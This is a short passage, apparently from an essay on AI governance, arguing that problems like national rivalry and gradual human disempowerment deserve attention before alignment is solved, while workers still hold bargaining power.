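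There are two reasons to start on these problems before alignment is solved. Mowshowitz calls solving alignment "Phase 1" and dealing with these problems "Phase 2", but one respondent to his review warns against treating them as a sequence, since national rivalry is already making alignment harder. The second reason comes from the argument for gradual disempowerment. If people's bargaining power comes partly from their work, they can demand a share of AI profits or a veto over automated armies more effectively now than after AI has taken their jobs.
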